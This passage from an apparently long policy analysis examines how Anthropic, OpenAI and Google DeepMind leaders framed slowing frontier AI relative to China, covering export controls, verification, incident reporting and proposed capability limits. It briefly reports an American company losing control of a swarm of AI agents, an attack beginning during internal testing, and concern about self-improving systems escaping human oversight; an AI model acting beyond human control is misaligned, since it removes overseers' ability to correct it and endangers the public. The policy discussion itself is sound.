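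In the same argument, Amodei accepted that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. But he feared that the United States might sharply limit its own AI, believing China would do the same, while China carried on. He therefore insisted that any agreement include strict verification. At least in the near term, he wanted a global slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

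Some simple arithmetic shows how these demands fit together. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *S* the number of months by which American labs slow down, and *C* the number of months by which Chinese labs slow down over the same period, willingly or not. Under Amodei's rule,

*S* ≤ *L* + *C*.

Amodei wants an extra one or two years for alignment. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". If the lead is six months, Chinese labs must be delayed by at least six months for American labs to slow down by one year without falling behind, and by at least 18 months for a two-year slowdown. Chip controls and action against distillation slow Chinese labs without Beijing's consent, which an agreement would require. Amodei wants to try both approaches, which makes sense unless the controls make Beijing less willing to agree.

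The rule is less clear about what happens to the lead. American labs that slowed down by the full *L* would use it up. Yet Amodei promised that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead. To keep the lead intact, Chinese labs would have to slow down at least as much as American ones (*S* ≤ *C*). His strategy would then require Chinese labs to be delayed by 12 to 24 months, whatever the current lead is.

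Timing is a bigger problem. Amodei thought a dangerous swarm might be possible between March and September 2027, but in Anthropic's favourable scenario from May, tighter controls produce a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028. Controls on chip sales take time to work because Chinese labs keep the chips they already have. In the months that worried Amodei most, American labs could therefore slow down by little more than their existing lead, plus whatever slowdown China agreed to, before Chinese labs caught up.

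Chinese competition was also putting pressure on the existing lead. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most models from American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). The best American models were still ahead, and the labs had stronger ones they hadn't released. But under Amodei's rule, every good Chinese model reduces how cautious American labs can be.

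### What had changed since January

Amodei had reversed his position on whether to slow down at all, and now called a slower pace necessary. He wanted labs to coordinate the slowdown and governments to support it, and he wanted to attempt a worldwide version.

His position on China had changed much less. The limit on the slowdown is the same as the January "buffer", and it brings back the idea of using the lead for safety, which Anthropic's May paper had left out. The September rule allows American labs to use the whole lead this way, up from a quarter in the version he described to Schneider in 2025.

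Amodei was also more willing to talk about a worldwide limit, though not much more hopeful. In a CBS News interview about the essay, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called the speed of progress a "warning sign". Guancha reported that he said all sides should agree on a speed limit for AI in the long run. He didn't know whether this was possible, because each side had such a strong military incentive to get ahead, but he thought they should try. According to Shultz, Amodei still thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was the one treaty the two countries could probably sign. He described his position on China as "hawkish".

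In July, Amodei signed a petition on the pace of AI development from staff at the AI companies. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic repeated its call that month for tighter export controls and a longer American lead. Amodei had come to think that AI was more dangerous, and his September essay used the danger as a reason for both a slower pace and stricter controls, rather than retreating from the chip policy under pressure from worried staff.

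### Reactions in the West

The heads of the main rival labs responded quickly and favourably. Altman and Musk backed the essay on the day it appeared, according to Puel. Guancha reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed that AI needed some slowing or supervision. Their agreement was unusual because, as Shultz observed, the men have little affection for one another. But their general support for a slower pace did not necessarily extend to Amodei's terms for China, and OpenAI later made its own proposals.

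Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had long opposed tighter chip controls, was unlikely to support Amodei's proposal because it asked the government to close a large market to Nvidia. Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. He said the United States was ahead of China and that whoever won in AI would win overall.

Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article in the online magazine UnHerd. The title ignores the main condition of Amodei's plan, that American labs must speed up again before Chinese ones overtake them. A better version of the objection is that nobody can measure the lead accurately enough to apply this condition. American labs would have to guess how good China's unreleased models were, and if they guessed too low, they would discover the mistake only after slowing down too much.

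Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agreed that the United States can't simply stop, but raised a related question about what it means to lead. An American lab might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country with a slightly better model also doesn't automatically dominate the battlefield, because drones require minerals, factories and trained engineers. He thinks the important question is whether one side can do something specific to the other that the other can't counter. This ambiguity is a serious problem for a rule that ties safety to a lead measured in months. If the lead is two months in cyberattack and ten in scientific research, American labs don't know how far they may slow down.

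Bauschard also accused Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as a weapon under the Chinese state's control. This criticism is less convincing because Amodei covers both cases. Either China loses control of its systems, which is dangerous, or it keeps control and gains military power.

Shultz attacked the other half of that sentence, the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks. His best evidence comes from the essay itself, which Amodei wrote partly because an American company had lost control of a swarm of agents. Amodei also said that similar incidents had happened across the industry. Shultz also objected that Amodei gave no evidence that people in China were unconcerned about losing control of AI, though Anthropic had noted in May that few Chinese labs publish safety tests.

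Other critics thought Amodei was protecting his business. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called him possibly the most annoying chief executive in the country. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really believed their models were dangerous, they could slow down on their own. He added that giving up some performance for a more reliable product was good business anyway.

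Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, made a fuller case from a different political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public, amid talk of a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown agreed then could help keep Anthropic ahead.

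In his newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also rejected the comparison with banking, because bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei had already accepted much of this argument. In June he had asked for a government power to block dangerous models, and in September he asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Karpf's objection applies better to the period before such a law exists, when a lab that lets evaluators in can presumably also restrict what they see.

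The China measures would also help Anthropic against its cheaper Chinese rivals. Shultz said distillation was a commercial concern that Amodei had presented as a national security threat. In July, supporters of open models had similarly blamed Anthropic for pushing the Trump administration towards closed models. Amodei replied that he didn't oppose open models but objected to selling chips to China, ChinaTechNews reported.

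Amodei's motives are hard to judge from outside because the same policies serve both commercial and safety purposes. Distillation costs Anthropic money, and it also helps Chinese labs catch up, which would leave American labs less time for caution. Amodei asked for restrictions on his own company too, which is evidence against a purely commercial motive. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the restrictions would burden Anthropic, and in September the burden was very small.

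Some Western commentators accepted the goal of pacing but doubted that China would join on these terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that Beijing would never accept an agreement that kept it permanently in second place. He proposed that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal that slowed both sides. Amodei had left less room in June for using restrictions as leverage in this way, because Beijing could agree to slow its labs and still fail his coalition's standard on AI-powered repression. China's commerce ministry treated the essay as proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony.

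### Part 2

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, mainly set out what he wanted from American law. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk, even one used only internally.

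The most important new proposal was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. When a lab finished a significantly better model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wanted to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

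Anthropic also took two steps alone. As an experiment, it adopted the same kind of 14-day wait, and it delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. These steps partly met Sacks's challenge. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

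*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had spent months studying ways to pace AI. The group's model assumed, generously, that the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements. In the median result, the rule delayed AI's ability to fully automate AI research by about two months, and its ability to automate nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A permanent 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the pause's effect.

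These estimates are very uncertain, but the measures fall far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. They also seem to fit roughly within a lead of several months, so by his own rule, American labs could adopt them without Beijing's agreement.

That may be why Amodei wrote so little about China this time. Lifland noted that he rarely mentioned international coordination. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer to the objection that China won't slow down, which is that America has other ways to restrain China, must weigh the competition against the need for safety, and has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. In September, Amodei had presented the lead mainly as a limit on how far American labs could slow down, but now he used it to reassure lawmakers that they had room to regulate.

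His requests on China were more specific than anything he offered on cooperation. He backed three chip-control bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and had already supported the first two in June. In July, Chow (2026) had reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three such measures to the annual defence bill, where they would have a better chance of passing. Mowshowitz supported all three, though he otherwise criticises Anthropic's strategy.

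Amodei still opposed a pause. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

This is hard to reconcile with another part of the essay. Amodei described Anthropic's strategy, a "race to the top", as setting an example that competitors copy because good recruits and customers prefer responsible companies. For example, he said job candidates tell the companies they turn down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in those practices. He denied that the strategy means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese customers, and few of the engineers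 DeepSeek or Moonshot wants to hire are likely to be considering Anthropic as well. Anthropic therefore has little of this influence over Chinese labs, so Amodei falls back on building powerful AI before they do.

Lifland disagreed with him most about how much time is needed. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No plausible American lead is that long, so he thought an agreement with China was probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing, while working to slow China down.

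His fallback is close to what Amodei recommends from the start. They differ over whether to try the offer to China first, despite the sacrifice it requires, and the answer depends mostly on how hard alignment is. If solving it takes only an extra year, a moderate lead can provide that time, and talks with Beijing are a useful addition. If it takes ten years, chip controls can't gain enough time, since Amodei himself expected them to delay China by at most a few years.

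On December 6, within a week of the second essay, Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should not pause unless a global pause included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" and added, "but we should try". He thought such a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. He was more open to a pause than when he had called one undesirable, but he still opposed a pause by the United States alone.

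Amodei considered another course more realistic. Advanced democracies would slow down under their own rules, while their security measures and export controls held China back. China would also limit its own development, because AI threatens the Communist Party. This would require no signed agreement or verification. But the plan relies on Beijing fearing AI enough to restrain it, and the party could act on that fear by restricting what ordinary people can use while its army and police, the users who worry Amodei most, carried on as before.

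## OpenAI: from a call for cooperation in Beijing to proposals for shared limits

OpenAI has changed its public position on China more than Anthropic has. In 2023 Altman asked Chinese researchers to help make AI safe. Two years later the company asked the White House to shut China out of American AI. In 2026 it began to propose international safety rules that China might join, usually with the United States leading the work. Different audiences explain some of the change. Altman made the 2023 appeal to a conference in Beijing, and OpenAI addressed the 2025 request to an administration that had just declared "global dominance" in AI to be its policy.

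### From Beijing to the Washington Post

In May 2023, Altman and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. They suggested an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and raised the idea of an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year. They reasoned that such systems "will have power beyond any technology yet created", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They wanted the public to set the limits democratically, but admitted they didn't yet know how to organise that.

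The next month, on June 10, 2023, Altman raised the subject by video link at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing. He said China had "some of the best AI talent in the world". He argued that alignment was hard enough to need the best minds from everywhere, and he hoped Chinese researchers would contribute. He was appealing to scientists, who could respond by publishing research, and his request required nothing of either government. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China at the time.

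On July 25, 2024, Altman published an article in the Washington Post with a different emphasis. He argued that the future of AI would be controlled either by the United States and its allies, who would develop the technology and spread its benefits, or by authoritarian governments, who would use it to keep and extend their power. He wrote that there was "no third option". He wanted better protection against theft, more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on what American companies could sell abroad, and new international institutions.

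He still favored some cooperation with China, writing that setting safety norms would require a continuing dialogue, and he mentioned the IAEA again. But he also suggested linking the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were setting up, and creating a fund for countries that accepted democratic rules for AI. OpenAI returned to the idea of a network of institutes in September 2026.

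After Trump won the 2024 election, Altman joined other technology executives in supporting him, Pringle (2024) reported in *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China in AI*.

### The 2025 submissions

OpenAI published an "economic blueprint" a week before Trump took office. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, presented it as a way for America to build on a large scale again and keep its edge over China, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new "blueprint"* (2025). In the blueprint, OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects and warned that the money would "flow to China-backed projects" if the United States didn't attract it. Lehane told Fox News that the American lead was "not guaranteed".

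OpenAI's fullest statement on China came on March 13, 2025, when Lehane (2025) sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan. DeepSeek had released R1 two months earlier. Lehane wrote that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but that it showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and warned against building on its models in critical infrastructure because Beijing could compel the company to manipulate them. Chinese companies do have to comply with government demands for data, so the legal risk is real. But a duty to obey certain orders is weaker than state control, and Lehane offered no other evidence of control when he made the claim.

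For chip exports, Lehane proposed keeping the three tiers of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule but changing who belonged in them:

- Tier I would take in any country that committed to democratic principles for AI and posed little risk of passing chips on. These countries would no longer face caps on how much compute they could buy.
- Tier II would shrink to countries with a record of letting restricted chips or other American technology reach China.
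- Tier III would consist of China and a few countries aligned with it, and the United States would bar them from "democratic AI systems".

The plan was therefore looser than Biden's rule toward most of the world but very strict toward China. Lehane defined the "total addressable market" as the whole world except China and its few allies, and said the government should help American companies win as much of it as possible. He also wanted Washington to coordinate global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips. This went beyond Anthropic's main concern, which has been to stop American chips from reaching China.

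Lehane used competition with China to argue for several things that OpenAI wanted anyway. He asked Washington to override state AI laws, arguing that these laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He also asked for a legal right to train on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese labs probably had the same data already and would ignore the copyright. He wanted safety testing to be voluntary, and he wanted the government to share intelligence about Chinese espionage with the labs and examine foreign models for back doors. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* repeated the point about state laws, telling California's governor that Chinese companies would benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors.

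Altman was less sure that the chip rules worked. In August 2025 he told CNBC that he was worried about China, but said of keeping chips from it, "My instinct is that doesn't work." He thought Washington might control the wrong item, or China might build its own chip factories or find some other way around the rules. This is close to Jensen Huang's view, though Altman didn't conclude, as Huang did, that America should sell more chips to China. It is also hard to reconcile with Lehane's submission, which presented export controls as a way to "protect America's AI lead". The two positions are consistent only if OpenAI cared more about the other half of Lehane's strategy, selling American AI to the rest of the world, which makes sense even if the controls don't fully work.

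OpenAI (2025) kept to its official position in its next submission, telling the White House in October that America's lead "ensures that AI will be built to benefit as many people as possible". Altman continued to speak more respectfully of Chinese developers than his policy staff did. In February 2026 he called Chinese technology companies' progress "remarkable" and said they were near the frontier in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable' as Global Tech Race Heats* (2026).

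### An atomic agency for AI

On May 13, 2026, as Trump prepared to meet Xi in Beijing, Lehane brought back the idea from 2023. He told reporters that the United States could use its lead in AI to set up a global body and "have countries around the world, including China, potentially participate". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that the body might resemble the IAEA, which includes China and sets safety standards for nuclear energy. Anthropic published *2028* the next day, arguing that engagement with China goes best when America has a large lead. Lehane also treated the lead as a source of influence, but he wanted to use it immediately to set up a body that China could join.

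He invited the Chinese government, rather than DeepSeek or any other developer, and didn't specify what it would have to do. One option for checking compliance is to use international inspectors, as the IAEA does. But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, China and the other three recognised nuclear powers admit those inspectors only to the civilian facilities they choose to offer. A close copy for AI would let the two countries that matter most decide which of their facilities could be inspected.

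The agency's history is more encouraging for Lehane. It grew out of an American proposal and began work in 1957, and China joined in 1984. So China can join an institution that America led in founding, although this took 27 years, and China built nuclear weapons in the meantime.

OpenAI's other policy papers from this period differ in how much room they leave for cooperation with China. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, called the United States "particularly well positioned" to shape global governance because its government has classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. *Keeping America out in front on AI* called for safety institutes to share their evaluations among "democracies and like-minded nations", which would leave China out. But *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* described frontier risks as international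 and called for nations in general to develop compatible safety frameworks.

By September, OpenAI had changed its position on US regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. Eighteen months earlier he had argued that state laws would help China, but this time he didn't mention China and wanted states to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted.

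Lehane also promised to work for compatible international rules on "when and how development should slow or stop". He still expected the United States to benefit. He argued that people and governments will adopt a technology only if they trust it, so strong safeguards are part of the infrastructure for "lasting American leadership". Lehane therefore sees safety as a way to win customers and so preserve the lead, whereas Amodei sees the lead as what gives developers time to work on safety.

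### "A one-page document"

Three days later, on the day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi should both receive the Nobel Peace Prize if they reached a deal on AI. He argued that neither country should let itself lose control of the technology in the contest over AI. He didn't expect such a deal to be difficult, and compared it to "a one-page document". ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) quotes the remark and then gives reasons to expect much less.

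In a one-page deal, both governments would make the same promise, presumably not to let competition push them into building systems that they can't control. Altman didn't name an inspector, and the two presidents would sign it, so the deal would bind Chinese labs only if Beijing chose to bind them. The two governments set a precedent in 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. But American officials preparing for Xi's visit wanted a joint working group with technical expertise and authority to negotiate, and they didn't get one before the summit.

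Altman is right that a statement of principle can be short, but putting it into practice is harder. If a government promises not to train an uncontrollable model, somebody has to decide which models are uncontrollable and find out whether a lab is training one. The same day, Amodei made a proposal centred on verification and attached a list of measures against China. Altman's version is easier for Beijing to accept, but either side could also break it more easily.

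According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane disclosed on September 15 that OpenAI had meanwhile been talking to its American rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks. He thought the three didn't need an antitrust exemption, and he named no Chinese company among the partners.

### The September 21 standards

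OpenAI set out its most detailed plan in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published two days before Altman spoke at the UN and three days before Xi arrived at the White House. The company asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models, with particular attention to recursive self-improvement.

*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes three areas the standards could cover. The first is measuring how far a lab has automated its own research and how much of that research runs without people. The second is human oversight, including which automated processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. The third is incidents, which labs and governments would track, report and classify by shared severity levels. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack as a preview of the risks, though it said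 recursive self-improvement hadn't directly caused the attack.

Of OpenAI's proposals, the incident rules were closest to the official talks. Over the preceding weekend, Bessent and He Lifeng had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reported that OpenAI wanted standards for failures in testing as well as after release. Including testing would matter to a hotline because the Hugging Face attack began during an internal test, and an agreement that covered only released products would have missed it. If the two governments ever settle what their incident channel is for, a shared severity scale would be an obvious idea to borrow.

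OpenAI didn't include China in its proposed process for writing the standards. It suggested building on the safety institutes of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. China has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. The work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies. CAISI published the unflattering tests of DeepSeek's model and belongs to the Commerce Department, so Chinese officials would have to accept safety standards from the department that also administers the chip controls.

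The plan would require very little of any country, including China. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. Beijing could therefore adopt all, some or none of them, and would check its own companies. OpenAI wanted developers of both open and closed models to have a say, and said the standards should not favour particular companies or countries. That could allow DeepSeek or Alibaba to take part, but OpenAI did not list any Chinese developer as a participant.

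The company compared its plan to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up authority over their own industries. The comparison supports the point about sovereignty but weakens the case for American leadership. Aviation standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and many financial ones from bodies such as the Financial Stability Board. China belongs to both and helps write their rules, but under OpenAI's plan it would receive rules written by others. The technology site Gizmodo, in an article excerpted in ChinaTechNews's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), asked whether Beijing would be happy to trust the United States to define global standards.

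Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, expected modest progress at first. She was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China, and the subheading of the article reporting her view calls communication between the two countries a "starting place" (Capelouto (2026), *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China on*).

### Altman at the Security Council

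On September 23, Altman addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), summarises the speech. Altman asked for international standards for evaluating capabilities and risks, for safeguards and for human supervision. He said labs shouldn't train a model without an extremely strong argument that people can control it. He considered the risk of catastrophe unacceptable whether someone estimates it at 10% or 0.1%.

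Altman also said that OpenAI had slowed down alone in the past and would do so again. Amodei's position is that American labs may slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, but Altman attached no such condition, at least in 凤凰网's account. Altman's promise is also vaguer, because he didn't say what would trigger a slowdown or how long one might last.

He also warned about concentrated power. No person, company or country should use AI to impose its view of the world on everyone else, he said, and people should reject that logic even when it favours them. A Chinese diplomat could quote this back at OpenAI, because in 2024 Altman had wanted America and its allies to shape global AI around their values, and Lehane asked Washington in a 2025 submission to help bring as much of the world as possible onto "democratic" infrastructure. Altman could answer that offering people a freer technology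 doesn't impose anything on them, but that is harder to argue when the plan also includes global bans on the Chinese alternative.

In the speech, Altman asked the same of China as of every other country and left governments to apply the standards. His immediate difficulty was with his own government. OpenAI's plan depended on Washington to lead, but Trump was rejecting global rules at the same time, as ABC News noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

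### Limits on superintelligence

By November, OpenAI had moved from proposing standards to proposing limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Altman and Brockman made a fuller proposal in a post titled "People must remain in control of the future".

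OpenAI wants frontier labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards work before each step beyond the current limit. The limits would loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

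The argument applies equally to American and Chinese systems. Altman and Brockman judge the danger by the gap between AI and people, whereas Amodei's rule also depends on the gap between America and China. "Every frontier lab" would include the best Chinese labs, though apparently only by implication. If they joined, they would have to stop at the same limits as OpenAI and pass the same tests before going further.

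Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen and, at each point, gives a probability to the fragment of text that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. A lower perplexity indicates a better model, so a limit would forbid labs from training a model to a perplexity below some agreed number until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

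A single number is attractive for an international agreement because it gives two governments that distrust each other a common measure to negotiate over, but someone has to choose the test. A model trained mainly on Chinese predicts Chinese text better than English text, so the choice of passages would affect which country's labs reached the limit first. Models also split text into tokens differently, and a fair comparison would have to adjust for that. The passages would need to stay secret from the labs, or a lab could train on them. Chinese labs are unlikely to trust a test kept by OpenAI or the US government, and American labs are unlikely to trust one kept by a Chinese lab or the Chinese government.

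Chinese models with open weights would in one respect be easier to check, because anyone can run them on a test passage without asking the developer. Only OpenAI can give outsiders the same access to its closed models. But this kind of check works only after release, and the proposal is meant to restrain labs before they build something dangerous. For models still in training, labs would have to report their own figures or admit inspectors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for governments to "facilitate monitoring and coordination" of pacing and encourage international collaboration, but that doesn't settle who would inspect a lab in Hangzhou.

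Anthropic objected to using perplexity as the measure. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's perplexity figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after it has learned to predict text. A Chinese or American lab could then comply with the limit and still build a much more capable system.

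The proposal also faces the problem that Amodei tried to solve with his conditions on China. Chinese labs that hadn't joined could overtake American labs waiting at a limit. To prevent this, OpenAI's limits have to be loose, the safety work has to be fast, or China has to take part. Altman and Brockman left the American lead out of their principle, but without Chinese participation, the size of that lead would still determine how long American labs could follow the principle without being overtaken.

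### Cooperation, or a way of keeping the lead?

OpenAI's own words give plenty of support to the suspicion that American-led standards are meant to preserve American dominance. The last section of its September 21 plan is headed "The United States should lead". *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described the plan as a coalition, and its members would be America and ten countries on mostly friendly terms with it. Lehane had written less than two weeks earlier that safeguards would support lasting American leadership. Whoever writes a technical standard can also build it around tests that its own companies already run, which makes compliance cheaper for them than for latecomers. OpenAI made the offer while blocking Chinese users and accusing Chinese developers of copying its models.

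However, the standards wouldn't restrict China's chips or require it to slow down, and Beijing would be free to ignore them. A company that only wanted to hold China back could seek more effective measures, several of which OpenAI had requested in 2025. Lehane named China as a possible member of the global body he proposed, and Altman's one-page deal would treat the two countries as equals. American leadership could also simply reflect the fact that most of the leading labs are American and CAISI already tests their models. Standards for reporting incidents would be useful to China even if Americans wrote the first draft.

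The September plan fits the suspicious reading better than the November one. Standards among America and its partners can give OpenAI what it wants without China, because they would reassure customers in the markets where OpenAI sells. The company therefore loses little if Beijing stays away. China already helps draft aviation standards, and inviting its safety association to help draft these would be a simple way to make the offer more convincing. Limits on superintelligence are different, because a Chinese lab that ignores them can undo the restraint of all the others. If Altman and Brockman are serious about their proposal, they need Chinese labs to accept it. That gives OpenAI a practical reason to seek cooperation, which it didn't have when it was asking only for standards.

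## Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Mistral

OpenAI's shared limits would have to cover its Western rivals as well as the Chinese labs. Apart from Anthropic, those rivals have written much less about China. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have fairly developed positions, although two of Microsoft's leaders describe the contest with China very differently. The evidence for Meta, xAI and Mistral is little more than occasional remarks by their leaders. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but their support doesn't show what they would ask of Beijing.

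### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis has been proposing international bodies for AI since at least October 2023, when he told the Guardian that governments could start with a scientific panel like the one that assesses climate research. A research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, might follow, and eventually an inspectorate like the IAEA. By February 2025 he was describing a "CERN for AGI", where countries would do the most advanced research together. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain.) A second body would watch for unsafe projects, and many countries would help govern how people used the systems.

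If China joined such a laboratory, American and Chinese researchers would learn each other's methods, which would be much closer cooperation than Anthropic or OpenAI has proposed. But CERN's founding treaty bans military work and requires the organization to publish its results. Governments are unlikely to accept either condition for a technology they expect to decide wars.

At Davos in January 2026, the moderator of a session with Hassabis and Amodei called a CERN-like organisation "a million years from where we are". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis named US-China competition as the main geopolitical obstacle and asked for something smaller, an international understanding on "minimum safety standards for deployment". He also thought a slightly slower pace might be good, though hard to coordinate.

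Amodei replied that if the US stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be "between me and Demis", and the two of them could work it out. Digital Watch wrote in its summary that both men supported limits on chip sales, but only Amodei argued for them in that exchange.

Hassabis set out his most detailed plan on July 14, 2026, in a personal essay. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. It would work like this:

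1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that meets them counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed.
2. Labs voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them with federal agencies and the US National Labs for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
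3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
4. If the danger grows, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

Hassabis hoped that other countries would then build shared standards on this American start. He doesn't mention China or chips, but a rule for models of any origin would cover Chinese ones. A Chinese lab that wanted American customers would have to hand an unreleased model to a body working with America's nuclear weapons laboratories. A company like DeepSeek might give up less by doing this than Google would, because it would soon publish the model's weights anyway.

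The body could stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese open-weight model that failed its tests, but it couldn't stop the developer from publishing the weights. Hassabis worries about such releases. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. His American tests can't prevent that unless Beijing adopts something similar. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials about the plan, but Axios didn't mention any Chinese lab leaders or officials.

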